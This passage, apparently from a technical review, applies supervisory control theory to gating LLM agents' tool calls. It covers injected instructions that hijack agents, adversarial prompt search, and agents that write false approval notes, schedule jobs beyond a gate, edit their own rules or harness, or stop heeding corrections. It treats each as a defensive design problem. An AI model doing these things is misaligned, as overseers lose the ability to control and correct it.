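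An agent cannot recover from errors such as deleting a database or publishing a secret. The compounding argument still largely applies to such steps, and a gate is useful because it replaces an irreversible action with a refusal that the agent can recover from.

### A refusal costs another call

In Ramadge and Wonham's theory, a forbidden event simply does not occur, and the plant does something else. A language model that proposes a forbidden tool call receives an error message, and the harness calls it again. It may then propose the same thing. Gu and Zhu model this as a replanning loop, which repeats the following round until the task ends:

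1. With some probability, the environment moves. A test finishes, for example, or an incident freezes releases. This costs nothing.
2. Otherwise, the model draws a proposal from a fixed set of probabilities that depends only on the current state.
3. If the gate admits the proposal, the harness executes it and the state changes.
4. If the gate refuses, the state stays the same and the refusal costs one unit.

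The designer decides how much an admitted call adds to the total. If it adds nothing, the total counts refusals, and if it adds one, the total counts calls to the model. Gu and Zhu call the expected total the intrusiveness of the gate. The total can also include a penalty for ending badly, such as having to hand the task to a human.

Their smallest example has a start, a room and a goal. At the start, the model proposes to enter the room with probability *a* and to go straight to the goal with probability 1 − *a*. In the room, it proposes a forbidden action with probability *b* and the exit to the goal with probability 1 − *b*. The room could be a web page with an injected instruction to take the forbidden action. Reading the page does no harm as long as the gate refuses that action, but the model may keep proposing it.

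The maximally permissive supervisor lets the model into the room, because the room is safe, and refuses only the forbidden action. Every run needs one call at the start. A fraction *a* of runs enter the room, where the model needs 1/(1 − *b*) calls on average before it proposes the exit. The expected number of calls is therefore

*1 + a/(1 − b)*

A stricter gate refuses entry to the room, and the model needs

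*1/(1 − a)*

calls on average before it proposes the direct route. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.9, the permissive gate costs 3 calls and the stricter one 1.25. As *b* approaches 1, the first cost grows without limit while the second stays at 1.25, so no upper bound exists on how much more intrusive the maximally permissive supervisor can be. In this example the stricter gate needs fewer calls whenever *b* is greater than *a*.

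In any single state, the maximally permissive gate refuses the fewest proposals, so no other safe gate needs fewer model calls per visit. A stricter gate can therefore save calls only by keeping the run out of states where the model makes many proposals that every safe gate must refuse.

Many harnesses limit the number of calls in a run, which also limits the cost. The two gates then differ in how often tasks fail. With a limit of *N* calls, the permissive gate fails if the model enters the room and then proposes the forbidden action on every remaining call, which has probability *ab^(N−1)*. The stricter gate fails only if the model asks to enter on every call, which has probability *a^N*. For the same *a* and *b* and a limit of ten calls, these probabilities are about 8% and one in ten million.

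### The least intrusive gate

Gu and Zhu prove that among all safe, nonblocking gates with the lowest expected cost, one permits everything that any of the others permits. It starts from the maximally permissive supervisor and compares two costs for each event that supervisor would allow. Let *J* be the lowest expected cost of finishing from a given state, and *c* the cost of an admitted call. The gate refuses the event exactly when

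*c + J(next state) > 1 + J(current state)*

The left side is the cost of admitting the proposal and continuing from the state it leads to. The right side is the cost of refusing it and staying in the current state. In the example, with every call counted, finishing takes 10 calls from the room and 1.25 from the start. Admitting the model to the room would take 11 calls in total and refusing it 2.25, so the gate refuses.

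To compute *J*, the designer needs an estimate of how often the model proposes each action in each state. If the estimate is wrong, the gate is still safe, because it only removes events from a supervisor that was already safe, but it can be very inefficient. Suppose the model proposes entering the room 99% of the time but, once inside, proposes the forbidden action only 1% of the time. If the designer estimates these figures at 50% and 99%, the rule selects the stricter gate, which needs 100 calls on average, whereas the permissive one would need 2.

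The two-phase release agent, whose tests and security scan may run in either order, is a more realistic case. Gu and Zhu assume that an injected "deploy now" takes effect only when the tests have run and the scan has not. In that state, the model proposes starting the rollout with probability *h* and running the scan otherwise. The gate refuses every rollout proposal because nobody has approved the patch, but each refused proposal uses up a call.

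A gate that made the scan run first would avoid that state altogether. While both checks are pending, the model proposes each with probability 0.425 and something unusable with probability 0.15. Once only the tests are left, it proposes them with probability 0.85. Suppose the model has just proposed the tests. If the gate admits them, the model needs 1/(1 − *h*) further calls on average to propose the scan. If the gate refuses, the model needs 1/0.425 calls to propose the scan and then 1/0.85 to propose the tests again, about 3.5 in all. Refusing is cheaper if

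*1/(1 − h) > 1/0.425 + 1/0.85*

which means that *h* has to be greater than 43/60, or about 72%. The designer can implement the order with one extra place in the Petri net, which the scan fills and the tests empty.

At *h* = 0.9, the premature requests add an average of 4.4 refusals per run under the maximally permissive supervisor and 1.2 under the least intrusive one. At *h* = 0.98, the averages are 24.4 and 1.2. If the model makes premature requests equally often after either check, changing the order does not reduce refusals. Below the threshold, the two supervisors are identical, so the refinement helps only when the model is badly hijacked, and only in some states.

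Gu and Zhu don't penalize the way a run ends, so discarding a rollout counts as no worse than publishing it. If the designer sets the penalty for a discarded rollout at more than about 6.3 times the penalty for a refusal, the least intrusive gate refuses the discard as well, and the agent has to wait until somebody lifts the freeze.

### How the model responds to a refusal

All these figures assume that the model is stationary, meaning that it draws from the same probabilities after a refusal as before. Gu and Zhu acknowledge that a real agent may instead adapt, repeat the refused call at every retry, or abandon the task. The error message goes into the model's context, so its probabilities are likely to change. The results for the room, with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.9, depend heavily on how they change.

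| Response to a refusal | Permissive gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|
| Draws again from the same probabilities | 3 calls on average | 1.25 calls on average |
| Never repeats a refused proposal | 1.38 calls on average | 1.2 calls on average |
| Repeats the refused proposal forever | 18% of runs never finish | 20% of runs never finish |

If the model learns from one refusal, the permissive gate is at most 1.5 times as bad as the stricter one for any values of *a* and *b*. If the model never learns, the permissive gate is slightly better. The unbounded ratio is therefore a reason for caution with one kind of model, not a general reason to prefer strict gates. Only experiments can establish how often models retry after a refusal.

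Gu and Zhu also assume that the model cannot see a list of the calls the gate would permit. A cooperative model with that list could avoid most refusals, but a hijacked one could still propose forbidden calls. An attacker would also learn at once what it would otherwise discover one refusal at a time. The gate can safely show the model which steps the workflow allows at that point, as long as this does not reveal the supervisor's further restrictions.

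### Predicting violations from past runs

A designer can also use probabilities to decide when to intervene. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor, earlier called Pro2Guard, that estimates the chance of a future violation from records of past runs. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

The designer picks a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The monitor counts how often past runs went from one state to another. In the stove example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of those times, so that transition gets a probability of about 17%. The monitor also adds one to the count of every transition that makes sense, so that rare events don't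 get a probability of zero. The result is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one.

During a run, the monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold, such as 0.9, the monitor either stops the run or adds a warning to the model's prompt. The model may ignore the warning because it is only text.

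Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevents most unsafe behaviour because it prevents most behaviour of any kind. Warnings did better on both measures than stopping the run at a threshold of 0.5, which suggests that even this weak model could often change course when warned.

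Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on a driving simulator whose software does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.7, it warned of collisions up to 38.7 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 0.3, it raised no false alarms, and it warned of a collision 12.6 seconds ahead in one scenario and a third of a second ahead in another.

The monitor's formal guarantee is that, with enough recorded runs, its estimate of the probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true value, with 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues calculate that this would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs for each household task. They used 30, so the guarantee does not cover the chains they tested. They say they wanted to find out whether the monitor is useful with little data.

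The chain assumes that the future depends only on the current state, and more data would not remove that assumption. A robot that has just read a hostile message and one that has not may both be in the kitchen with the stove on, and the chain assigns them the same chance of staying safe. A gate that cannot tell two histories apart has the same problem, but here the problem distorts a probability.

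A worst-case supervisor can't stop the clock or force the robot to come back, so leaving the kitchen is the last step it can refuse. It therefore has to refuse every exit while the stove is on, even a one-minute trip to the front door. ProbGuard can allow that trip if robots have usually come back in time, at the risk that some will not.

The one-phase release agent shows the size of this trade-off. Its worst-case supervisor forbids every rollout because a freeze could begin during one, though this would happen in only about 2% of them. An accurate monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would let every rollout start, so a company that released weekly would have a freeze begin during a rollout about once a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on what such a release would damage, which neither theory can determine.

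A designer can also run such a monitor alongside a code gate. Like a model judge, the monitor leaves the gate's guarantee intact if it can only add refusals or warnings. A monitor doesn't help the one-phase release agent, because that agent's gate refuses every rollout before the monitor has anything to predict.

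## Theory for controllers whose output changes the system they control

Ramadge and Wonham's theory keeps the plant and the supervisor separate, with a fixed list of events and a supervisor that the plant cannot alter. A language model's output can break this separation. The output enters the context for the next turn, and an agent that can write files may also save notes for later runs, create new tools or edit its own harness.

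How much of the supervisor's guarantee still holds depends on what the model's output changes. The output may change only the state of the run, as when the model writes a plan and rereads it later. It may add events that the designer never listed, as when the model writes a new tool. Or it may change the supervisor, as when the model edits the rules that restrict its own actions.

### Output that changes the state

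Suppose the release agent writes in its notes that the reviewer has approved the patch, although nobody has. On the next turn, the model reads the note and proposes the rollout. The gate finds no approval in its own record and blocks the rollout. The system stays safe because the false note only makes the model more likely to propose a sequence of calls that L already contains.

The guarantee fails if the gate relies on something the model can write. If the harness kept approvals in the same notes file, the model's sentence would count as an approval.

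If an agent's notes outlast a run, the gate's record of what the agent has read must last as long as the notes do. Take the earlier rule against emailing outsiders once the agent has read both private data and a stranger's web page. On Monday the agent reads both and saves a summary. On Tuesday a new run loads the summary and proposes an email to an outsider. A gate that starts every run with an empty record will permit the email, because its record omits Monday's reading, which can still influence the agent through the summary.

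### How far a prompt can steer a model

Researchers have separately studied how far someone can steer a model by choosing its input, treating the model as the plant and the prompt as the control. They also use "controllable" in a different sense, calling a system controllable if some input can take it from any state to any other.

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues gave the first such analysis of language models in *Taming AI Bots* (2023). They defined a meaning as a set of sentences that a given classifier treats as equivalent, and argued that a well-trained model can reach any meaning, though perhaps with a small probability. Under further assumptions, they showed that a suitable prompt makes reaching a chosen meaning almost certain. A skilled adversary could therefore steer a chatbot into any state, but they added that a designer could adjust the sampling to divert the model before it enters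 an undesirable one.

*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) dropped the restriction to meaningful sentences and defined the state as the whole sequence of tokens so far. Each step adds one token, which either comes from outside or is sampled by the language model. The reachable set contains every output that some prompt can produce from a given starting text.

"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" reports an experiment on 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia. For each passage, the researchers searched for a prompt of up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make its true next token the model's top choice. They succeeded over 97% of the time with each of three models, the largest of which had 40 billion parameters. When the target was one of the 75 tokens the model already considered most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the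 time. When targets were drawn evenly from the model's whole ranking, the success rate for the smaller Falcon-7b was 46%. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

These figures are lower bounds, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. They also concern a single token, whereas a tool call contains many. The search used the models' internal gradients, which an outside attacker may not have. But the figures support the cautious assumption that a model may propose any available call, because a low initial probability did not reliably stop a prompt from producing a token.

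Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit for one self-attention layer, the part of a model in which tokens exchange information. If the existing text moves the layer's output more than a threshold distance from the target, no prompt of a given length can correct it. This threshold rises in proportion to the prompt's length, so the theorem rules out fewer outputs when an attacker can add more text to the context.

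*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) applies feedback to a model's internal activations instead of its prompt, and argues that the probabilities in Soatto and colleagues' result may be negligible in practice. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys such methods and the use of language models to design controllers.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate reachable sets by sampling. Suppose an output can fall into *N* classes, and the tester draws at least

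*m = max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p))*

outputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample then includes every class that occurs with probability *p* or more. For two classes, safe and unsafe, with *p* = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this takes 368 outputs. The result needs no assumptions about how the model works, but it holds only for the distribution of inputs the tester chose. An attacker chooses different inputs, so a clean sample does not show that unsafe outputs are out of reach.

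Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for stories with a given formality between 0 and 1, and told them after each attempt how far off they were. Without examples, none of the models could cover the whole range within five turns from at least 90% of the opening texts, but two could when the prompt included five examples. Control improved with size in models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but even the largest missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random answers. Frontier models are much larger and may do far better.

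### Output that adds new events

A supervisor decides only about the events the designer listed. If the agent writes a tool called "quick_release", what remains of the guarantee depends on how the harness treats the tool:

- If the gate refuses every unknown event, the tool never runs. The supervised system stays safe and nonblocking, exactly as before, but the agent gains nothing from the tool.
- If the tool runs in a sandbox and each of its consequential actions passes through the gate as an ordinary call, safety also survives. A tool that calls "publish" five times makes five proposals, and L already contains that sequence.
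- If the gate admits the whole tool as one new event, the old proof doesn't cover it. The designer has to add the tool's effects to the plant and compute the supervisor again.

A new tool can also add uncontrollable events. If the agent schedules a job that has its own password and will publish the release at midnight, the gate can refuse the scheduling step but cannot stop the job after that.

Robust supervision covers new tools that the designer foresaw. Lin (1993), in *Robust and adaptive supervisory control of discrete event systems*, studied plants known only to belong to a set of possibilities, and gave a necessary and sufficient condition for one supervisor to produce the desired behaviour in all of them. Bourdon, Lawford and Wonham (2005), in *Robust Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, extended this to nonblocking supervisors and let each possible plant have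 its own events and rules. The number of plants must be finite, and no event can be controllable in one plant and uncontrollable in another. A designer could therefore include a plant for each tool they foresee the agent writing, but not for tools nobody thought of. The condition on events also excludes any tool that turns a step the supervisor can block, such as publishing, into an automatic one.

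Adaptive supervision narrows the set of possible plants during the run. Suppose a gate has no information on whether an email tool sends messages at once or saves drafts first. When the gate receives the event "draft saved", it can rule out the version that sends at once and may be able to permit more actions. This reasoning assumes that the true plant never changes, but an agent that writes tools could later build a plant that the supervisor has ruled out.

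Limited-lookahead supervision, introduced by Chung, Lafortune and Lin in 1992, was designed for plants that change. *Limited Lookahead Policies for the Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Moulton, Marasco and Rudie, 2020) illustrates it with air traffic around an airfield, where every arriving aircraft adds a part to the plant. After each event, the supervisor works out everything that could happen in the next *N* events and computes the least restrictive choice that is safe within that window. An optimistic supervisor assumes that runs still legal at the end of the window are safe, while a conservative one treats them as illegal.

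The one-phase release agent shows why the length of the lookahead window matters. The forbidden outcome can follow three events: the rollout starts, an incident freezes releases, and the rollout completes. An optimistic supervisor that looks three events ahead blocks the start. If it looks only two events ahead, it permits the start and detects the possible outcome only when it can no longer prevent it.

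A conservative supervisor has the opposite problem. Incidents and thaws can alternate forever, and the gate cannot block either, so every window ends with an undecided run that the supervisor cannot prevent. It therefore finds no safe action, however long the window is, even for the two-phase design, which is safe. Moulton and colleagues give sufficient window lengths for when safety is the only requirement, but these exist only if the number of consecutive uncontrollable events is limited.

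To look ahead, a controller must also predict the plant's next events, including any from tools the agent has not yet written. Grigorov and Rudie (2005), in *Issues in Optimal Control of Dynamic Discrete-Event Systems*, studied systems whose parts appear and disappear during a run. In one example, a company needs forty logs and can rent one truck at a time. Its controller plans four events ahead and sends a big truck, expecting to use it again for the next load. Only a small truck is available by then, and the company makes $1,600 instead of the $1,650 it would have made by starting with the small one. Grigorov and Rudie conclude that distant predictions are unreliable without a good model of how the system changes.

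### Output that changes the supervisor

If an agent can edit its gate's rules, the gate becomes part of the plant. The agent can then delete the rule about freezes and publish during a freeze, and the theorem about the old gate does not rule this out.

The guarantee can still hold if something outside the agent's control decides which edits take effect. An outer gate could treat "install these rules" as a controllable event and allow it only if the new rules keep every possible continuation of the current run within the acceptable set. New rules that only add refusals always meet this condition. For other edits, the outer gate has to analyse the proposed rules, so it should accept only rules written in a language simple enough to analyse. Ray's undecidability result shows that such analysis can already be impossible for rules with two unlimited counters.

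Even a change that everyone wants sometimes has to wait. Suppose a one-phase rollout is under way when a company decides to forbid releases during freezes. No supervisor can enforce the new rule from that state, so the company has to let the rollout finish before switching supervisors.

Macktoobian and Wonham (2022), in *Automatic Reconfiguration of Untimed Discrete-Event Systems*, treat this kind of change within the standard theory. The designer adds reconfiguration events that are possible only in certain states. When a user outside the system requests a change, Macktoobian and Wonham work backwards from a suitable state to determine whether the supervisor can guarantee that the system reaches it after finitely many events. *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (2021) describes a related method for replacing a drone's controller in flight. The designer specifies a safety rule for the transition,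 and the new controller must complete the switch without deadlock. Both methods help with planned changes, but neither makes it safe for a controller to install an unchecked successor.

### Agency as authority over the controller

Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, put many of these changes into one mathematical model, but with the roles reversed, so that the AI agent is the controller and the plant is a physical system such as a vehicle. They define agency as authority to change parts of the controller during operation. A system that runs without human help but always follows the same control law is autonomous but has no agency in this sense. They rank agency in five levels, each including the powers of those below it.

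| Level | What the agent may change while it runs | Resulting kind of system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Fixed |
| 2 | Its parameters and memory | Varies with time |
| 3 | Which preset strategy or tool it uses | Switches between modes |
| 4 | The workflow that connects the components | Changes structure |
| 5 | Its objectives and the design of the controller | Redesigns itself |

The state of their model contains the agent's memory, parameters, current strategy, workflow and goal as well as the physical state. They then ask when the whole system settles down. For each mode they assume a Lyapunov function, a number that measures the distance from the target and shrinks at a rate γ while the agent changes nothing. A switch of mode may multiply this number by up to ν. Adapting the parameters slows the shrinking by an amount *a*, which Eslami and Yu calculate from the speed of adaptation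 and the system's sensitivity to it. They prove that the physical state converges to the target if the average time between switches is longer than

*ln ν / (γ − a)*

provided that *a* is less than γ. If γ is 1 per second and ν is 2, switches have to be at least 0.69 seconds apart on average. If adaptation uses up half of γ, the figure doubles to 1.39 seconds. An agent can therefore make a system unstable by switching too often between strategies that are each stable, even if every switch looks like the best choice at the time. In a simulation without adaptation or delay, the formula required 1.30 seconds between switches, and the observed boundary of stability was at about 1.2.

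The condition for all five levels requires the rate γ to exceed the sum of five terms, which account for adapting parameters, revising goals and designs, delays, switching strategies and rebuilding the workflow. Delays include the time the model takes to generate text and wait for tools. If different agents control different terms, none of them can check the condition alone.

Eslami and Yu describe the condition as sufficient but conservative, and accept that its constants may be hard to establish for decisions made by a language model. The condition also fits software agents poorly because, in the theorem for the full system, the agent's memory converges to a fixed point along with the plant, whereas a language model's context keeps growing. And after an agent deletes a database, there is no distance from the target that shrinks with time. For such agents, the theorem is more useful as advice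 to limit how often they change their own workflow than as a guarantee.

In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey language models in physical control systems and recommend a narrower role, in which the model occasionally sets parameters, such as a target or a limit, and a fast controller with proven stability handles the rest of the control. They call the model a supervisor, meaning that it sets goals rather than forbids events.

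They write the model's choice as the ideal value plus an error δ. If the controller's output changes by at most *K* units for each unit of change in the parameter, the disturbance to the control input is at most

*K × |δ|*

Suppose a model sets the target temperature for a heater whose controller changes the power by at most 50 watts per degree. If the model's target is wrong by four degrees, the power is wrong by at most 200 watts. A controller that tolerates disturbances of that size keeps the system stable.

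Du and Chan assume that large errors are improbable rather than impossible, and they call their stability argument "a design template, not a theorem". They regard the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. The bound also requires a meaningful measure of how wrong a choice is. A target can be slightly off, but deleting a file instead of reading it can't usefully be called a small error, so decisions of that kind still need a gate.

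### Agents that improve their own harness

Some agents make lasting changes to their own harness (their prompts, code, tools and workflow) to improve their results. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies such agents when the underlying model stays fixed. The agent proposes edits in response to failed tasks, and a validation rule determines which ones to adopt. An edit can fix those failures but break tasks that used to succeed.

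Let *Z* be the agent's failure rate, *g* the edit's contribution to the overall average score from tasks that failed, and *d* the largest average change it may cause on tasks that succeeded. The edit is certain to raise the expected score if

*g > (1 − Z)d*

The right side is the most the edit could lose on the successful tasks. Suppose an agent fails 20% of its tasks, and an edit may change results on the other 80% by up to 0.05 on average. The largest possible loss is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the edit has to repair more than a fifth of the failures.

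The designer can only estimate these quantities from a sample of tasks, so Cai and colleagues' rule adopts an edit only if the estimated gain exceeds the possible loss after allowing for sampling error. They prove that the guaranteed gains add up over many edits, with a probability the designer can set in advance. The designer needs fresh validation data after each adoption because the next edit must improve on the new agent.

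The rule can improve the agent only up to a ceiling, because an edit cannot gain more than the failures that remain, while the possible loss and the sampling error don't shrink with them. For example, if each task either succeeds or fails, *d* is 0.05 and the combined error is 0.03, the rule cannot approve any further edit once the failure rate falls to about 7.6%, even though better edits may still exist. Cai and colleagues show that a rule can go beyond this ceiling if it measures each edit's actual losses instead of assuming the largest permitted loss. They also construct a case in which a successful edit leaves the agent unable to generate another edit that qualifies.

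This theory concerns average scores, so it gives no protection against forbidden events. An edit that removed the check for release freezes might well raise the score, because the agent would finish more tasks, and the edit could then pass the validation rule. The gate and the validation rule therefore have to stay outside the part of the harness that the agent is allowed to edit.

An agent that can also change how it learns may become harder to correct. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) analyses edits that improve an agent's current performance but remove the guarantee that, after enough examples, it will do well on new cases, whatever distribution they come from. This guarantee requires a limit on the capacity (the ability to fit arbitrary answers) of the models the agent can reach through its edits. For example, an agent that can store an unlimited list of exceptions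 can obey every correction it has received without changing its behaviour in any similar case.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, apply this result to safety. They argue that tests of current behaviour are not enough for self-modifying agents, which must also remain "teachable", or able to learn from future corrections. In one example, an agent learns from both task rewards and human corrections, but gradually reduces the weight of the corrections to almost nothing. It keeps improving at its tasks and looks competent, while the same amount of correction changes it less and less. Wang and colleagues produced this pattern in a small synthetic study, but do not claim to have shown it in deployed systems.

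The capacity condition does not settle whether an agent will learn from corrections. Any size limit on the harness satisfies it, because only finitely many harnesses fit within the limit. But even for one kilobyte of editable text, the textbook bound for finite families requires about 111,000 examples to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a harness consistent with all of them errs on at most 5% of new cases. Learning can also succeed without such a guarantee, since large neural networks can often memorise their training data and still generalise well. An agent that fails the capacity condition may therefore still learn from corrections, although the guarantee no longer applies.

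Wang and colleagues therefore also propose direct tests. After each round of edits, a developer gives the agent a fixed batch of corrections and measures how much its behaviour changes. For an agent that edits only its harness, the developer could correct a few cases and then test similar ones that the corrections did not mention.

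## Experiments on who orders the steps, code or model

Fixed code guarantees that each step runs, but the theory does not predict whether the results will be better. Testing this requires running the same model on the same task, with the same prompts and tools, once with code choosing the steps and once with the model choosing them. Few studies do this. Most also change the tools, prompts or rules, which makes it hard to tell what caused any difference in results.

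### COBOL programs translated both ways

*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) comes closest to varying only who controls the workflow. Three models translated old COBOL programs into Python under two arrangements. In the fixed arrangement, code applies the model's edits, validates them and runs the tests in the same order every time, with a limit on retries. In the other, the model chooses the tools, their order, the repairs and when to stop. Both arrangements use the same models, prompts, tools, settings and source programs.

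The 382 programs come from a standard test suite for COBOL and average about 1,200 lines. Lwin and Kumar translated each program repeatedly and measured four things:

- Accuracy is the share of a program's tests on which the translation gives the same output as the original.
- The success rate is the share of runs that produce a translation with no runtime errors that passes every test.
- The 5th percentile is an accuracy that about 95% of a program's runs reach.
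- The worst tenth is the average accuracy of a program's worst 10% of runs.

| Model | Who orders the steps | Accuracy | Success rate | 5th percentile | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code | 0.966 | 0.902 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Model | 0.964 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Code | 0.969 | 0.910 | 0.962 | 0.956 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Model | 0.964 | 0.937 | 0.958 | 0.951 |
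| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Code | 0.961 | 0.872 | 0.951 | 0.943 |
| Grok-Code-Fast-1 | Model | 0.958 | 0.906 | 0.941 | 0.934 |

With all three models, the fixed order has higher accuracy but a lower success rate, because runs under model control failed less often but passed fewer of their tests when they did fail. Accuracy gives credit for partly correct translations, and the success rate does not. A successful run has an accuracy of 1, so we can calculate the average accuracy of the failed runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 9.8% of runs failed under the fixed order, and they must have passed about 65% of their tests on average to bring the overall accuracy to 0.966. Under model control, 8.2% failed, and those runs passed about 56%. The same calculation gives 66% under the fixed order and 43% under model control for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and 70% and 55% for Grok-Code-Fast-1.

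This may be partly because a model that can keep trying repairs some translations that were almost right, so the ones that still fail are the worst. But these repairs alone would have raised overall accuracy, and it fell slightly, so other translations must have got worse.

Accuracy differs by only 0.002 to 0.005. Success rate differs by five to eleven times as much, or roughly 6 to 13 of the 382 programs. Lwin and Kumar do not report the number of repeated runs or any margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. They conclude that the fixed order is more robust without reducing quality. But a company that wants to replace a working program can't use a translation that fails a third of its tests, so success rate is probably the more useful measure for this task, and it is higher when the model orders the steps.

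The evidence that fixed order makes results steadier is also mixed. With Grok-Code-Fast-1, fixed order's advantage was 0.003 on average and 0.009 in the worst tenth of runs, so it narrowed the spread. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the advantage was 0.005 in both, so the worst runs improved only as much as the average.

Lwin and Kumar also compared one final translation per program from each arrangement. Translations made in the fixed order passed 9,006 tests, and those made under model control passed 8,986. The counts for the separate parts of the test suite add up to 9,084 and 9,029 instead, so these totals are approximate, but the gap is under 1% either way.

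The difference in cost was much clearer. On the more complex groups of programs, a successful translation often took between 1.75 and 2.25 million tokens under model control, and about 400,000 to 700,000 under the fixed order. For programs that read and write sequential files, it cost over $140 under model control and about $40 under the fixed order. These figures are per successful translation, so they already account for the difference in success rates.

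A team could use the savings for a second attempt. However, the 5th percentile is within 0.01 of the average, which suggests that repeated runs of the same program usually score alike and that a second attempt would often fail on the same programs as the first. If failures were independent, two attempts under the fixed order with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would produce at least one successful translation 99% of the time.

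The task suits a fixed order unusually well because every program needs the same stages and existing tests determine whether a translation works. Lwin and Kumar expect model control to do better when a specification is incomplete or the work is exploratory, but they did not test this.

### A program that operates a computer

Qi and colleagues, who used the eight-page example to argue that only code can guarantee a loop, add that the usual remedies, retries and required output formats, don't change this. A retry may correct an error, but the model also samples the decision to retry. A required output format ensures that a tool call is well formed, but the call can still be the wrong one. Their claim that errors must compound over a long run is weaker because it depends on the independence assumption discussed earlier.

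Their evidence for putting control in code is an agent that operates a computer through its screen. It solved 86.8% of tasks within 15 steps on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. The public leaderboard lists 72.1% for the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with up to 100 steps. The best system they list, built on a different model, reached 80.4%.

These figures do not isolate the effect of control flow, partly because Qi and colleagues scored their agent on only three of the benchmark's domains, while the leaderboard totals apparently cover all of them. A fairer comparison uses only those three domains, where their agent still leads Sonnet 4.6 working alone, by 93.5% to 78.5% on browser tasks, 80.0% to 60.2% on tasks that involve several applications, and 100% to 91.7% on operating-system tasks.

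But the two agents also differ in their prompts, their tools and how they read the screen. A step may also cover different amounts of work in each, since a function in a program can do work that would take another agent several turns. Qi and colleagues' design changes the context as well as what orders the steps. When a function returns, the program keeps only a summary of its work, so the context grows with the depth of nested calls instead of the number of steps. The shorter context might explain much of the improvement.

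Separating these causes would require an experiment that keeps the functions, prompts and context handling the same but lets the model choose which function runs next. Without that comparison, the result shows that an agent run by code can do very well on screen tasks, but not that moving control into code accounts for the 15-point lead.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in the code

A workflow written by a programmer may contain knowledge that the model-run agent never receives. Qiu and colleagues, who built the system for diagnosing Java memory faults at Alibaba, tried to separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of whether code or the model orders the steps. They used TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips that must satisfy explicit requests, such as a budget, and unstated commonsense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice.

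On 1,000 test tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, Qiu and colleagues' fixed workflow met every constraint in 35.56% of plans, compared with 18.00% for ATLAS, a Google system of several cooperating agents, and 10.40% for a plain agent loop. They then put all the workflow's rules in the other systems' prompts and tested them on 100 tasks. The fixed workflow scored 37.2, ATLAS 24.5 and the plain loop 17.0. They attribute the remaining gap to the workflow's code enforcing the rules, because a model can still break a rule it has read.

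Some of their numbers are hard to reconcile. They describe the scores in the second test as the average share of constraints satisfied, but by that measure the fixed workflow would have scored about 71 in the main test and ATLAS about 64. They also report only 11 violations of commonsense rules in 1,000 plans, but in their main results 45.6% of plans broke at least one. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

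The experiment also doesn't test an arrangement in which the model chooses the steps and code enforces the rules. The fixed workflow avoids repeated restaurants by removing used ones from the list of options. A gate could prevent repeats in a model-run loop by rejecting any repeated booking. The comparison therefore shows that checks in code work better than rules in a prompt, but not that code also needs to choose the order of steps.

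The results on explicit requests fit this reading. Qiu and colleagues explain that their workflow focused on the commonsense rules. It met all of those rules in 54.44% of plans, compared with 31.00% for ATLAS, but met all the explicit requests in only 38.89%, compared with 42.00% for ATLAS.

Much of the benefit of their production systems also comes from blocking actions. To diagnose a memory fault, an engineer may need to copy a program's memory to a file, which pauses the program. The workflow blocks the copy until the machine has stopped serving users. Before they added this check, about six incidents per quarter involved a copy taken from a machine in use, and afterwards none did.

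A second workflow sorts crash reports from an Android app. False reports to engineering teams fell from about 30% to 8%, and Qiu and colleagues credit two checks for the drop. One sends a crash to a person if the software cannot match it to a line of source code, and the other blocks a report if no recent change could explain the crash. In supervisory terms, all three checks forbid an event after certain histories, so the rest of the workflow does not have to be fixed.

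### How closely models follow a known procedure

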